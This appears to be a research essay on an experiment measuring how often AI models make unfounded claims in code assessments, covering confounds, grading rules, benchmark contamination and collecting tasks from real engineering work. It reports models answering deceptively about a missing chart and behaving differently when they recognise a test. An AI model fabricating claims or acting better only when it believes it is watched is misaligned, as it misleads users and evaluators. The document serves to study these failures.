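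| Option to abstain | Models seldom use it in assessments | Models mostly drop false claims | Models drop true and false claims alike |
| Announced checking | A larger fall in unfounded claims than a request for care produces | No larger effect than a request for care | Safer wording but little gain in accuracy |
| Delayed predictions | More overconfidence than on predictions that resolve the same day | Equal accuracy for equally difficult predictions | Probabilities barely related to outcomes |

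The direct questions should best separate the weak-checking and ordinary-error views. Every statement in the experiment is equally easy to check, whichever question prompted it, so a gap for claims of equal difficulty would have to come from habits the model already had. On the weak-checking view, such habits arise because developers can automatically grade answers about return values but not answers about design. Someone who holds the ordinary-error view would have to explain why a model that knows the right answer gives the wrong one mainly in assessments.

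If warning a model that its answers will be checked had a large effect, that would be good evidence for the weak-checking view. The absence of an effect wouldn't refute the view, because a habit learned in training may persist regardless of the prompt, and the model may treat the warning as false.

OpenAI's missing-chart test is some evidence against the ordinary-error view, because a model as capable as GPT-5.2 should easily notice that there is no image, yet it answered deceptively 54% of the time under lenient prompts. But the test used factual questions about charts, so it can't show whether models fabricate more when the user wants a judgement. The experiment therefore needs both kinds of question.

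The results needn't favour one view, and different developers' models might fit different views because their training differs.

### How the experiment could mislead

Even with the same artefacts and the same number of claims, several things could produce a false rise or hide a real one. Difficulty is the hardest to control, particularly when the experiment uses different artefacts for the two kinds of question. Matching tasks by how long they take people probably isn't enough. The LessWrong post *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that a clearly defined two-hour task and a vague one may have quite different success rates. Matching by price is no better, since payments for the freelance jobs in the SWE-lancer benchmark had little to do with difficulty. The post recommends recording several properties of each task, including the combined cost of the human and AI labour it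 takes. Asking about each claim directly is a more precise control, but it works only for claims that make sense outside the assessment.

Length matters again in the answers without a quota. On HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. This discourages padding, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and on the original HealthBench it is about twice as large. Reporting the number of claims alongside the share that are unfounded avoids that choice.

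The checker needs a rule for scoring hedged statements. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, count a statement as a hallucination only if the model presents it "without qualifying language". That makes sense for a medical answer that lists possible causes, but in a code review it would let a model write that every function "may crash" on unusual input without any of those claims counting as hallucinations. The averaging function can't crash on an empty list, so the checker should also mark "may crash on an empty list" as false.

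Both human and model checkers make mistakes. OpenAI's grading model agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, and a closer look at the disagreements suggested that the model tended to find more real errors. The experimenter should mix the statements from both questions, hide which question each one came from, and have a second person review any disputes. The experimenter should still estimate the judge's error rates separately for each question and model. Norman and colleagues add that experts should help from the start, which they say they learned "the hard way" while building their own set of questions. In this experiment, working programmers should choose the functions and write the rules for marking claims.

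Newer models may also behave better because they recognise a test. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with two models. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in cases where neither model showed such awareness. An experimenter who can read the models' reasoning could also exclude the cases that show awareness, although a model may recognise a test without writing it down. A short function with a request for exactly eight statements looks a lot like a test, so putting some of the questions inside longer, ordinary requests would help.

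Finally, a model's training data may have included the artefacts and other people's comments on them. A review of a famous function could then be accurate because of memorisation. Using code written after the newest model's training ended avoids this, but only if the code stays private. Once the experimenter publishes a fixed set of artefacts, the risk that a model was trained on them grows with each new release. Norman and colleagues, however, want benchmarks to be open so that others can repeat them. A compromise would be to publish the prompts, the marking rules and half the functions, then check that models score about the same on the other half. The feature-portfolio post suggests keeping separate, dated collections of tasks for its cost measure, which would also work here. Testing a few models on both the old and the new collection would show how the two compare.

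### Tasks from ordinary work

Private, recent and realistic artefacts are hard to find, but companies produce them every day. Rowan Huang's *benchmarking real work* (May 2026) proposes collecting them as engineers and researchers work. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a short note on what they intend to do. When they finish, they save the result. A model then expands the note into a full specification and drafts conditions that a judge model could use for grading. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point, and either the judge model or the engineer grades the attempt.

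The engineer can grade an attempt quickly because they have just done the task themselves. Huang expects grading to take less than 5% of the time the task took, or under half an hour for a ten-hour task. Clear failures take even less time, and most of the effort goes into borderline cases.

Huang designed this to test how well agents do the work, but it would also suit the paired questions. The experimenter could give a model the engineer's finished change and ask what the change does in a particular case, then ask in a new conversation whether the change is well designed. The engineer already knows the code, so they could check the model's claims much faster than a stranger could. After six months, the project's records would also show which of the model's warnings came true. But the engineer may be a poor judge of criticism of their own work, so someone else should check the claims the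 engineer disputes.

Huang acknowledges that the proposal has limits. Writing good conditions for the judge is difficult and still needs a person's attention. Strategy documents and exploratory research are hard to grade even for the person who produced them, so the most open-ended tasks would remain scarce. As a partial solution, Huang suggests testing such skills inside larger projects that have a clearer goal but still require an agent to set priorities. Those tests can be very expensive.

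Another problem with using the expanded specification to study open-ended work is that it may remove some of the vagueness that made the task open-ended. By the end of a task, the engineer has decided many things that were undecided at the start, such as which cases to handle and how fast is fast enough, and a specification written then may include those decisions. Researchers could measure how much an unclear goal contributes to overclaiming by giving some agents only the original saved note and others the full specification, then comparing how often each group overclaims. The project and the underlying work would be the same for both groups.
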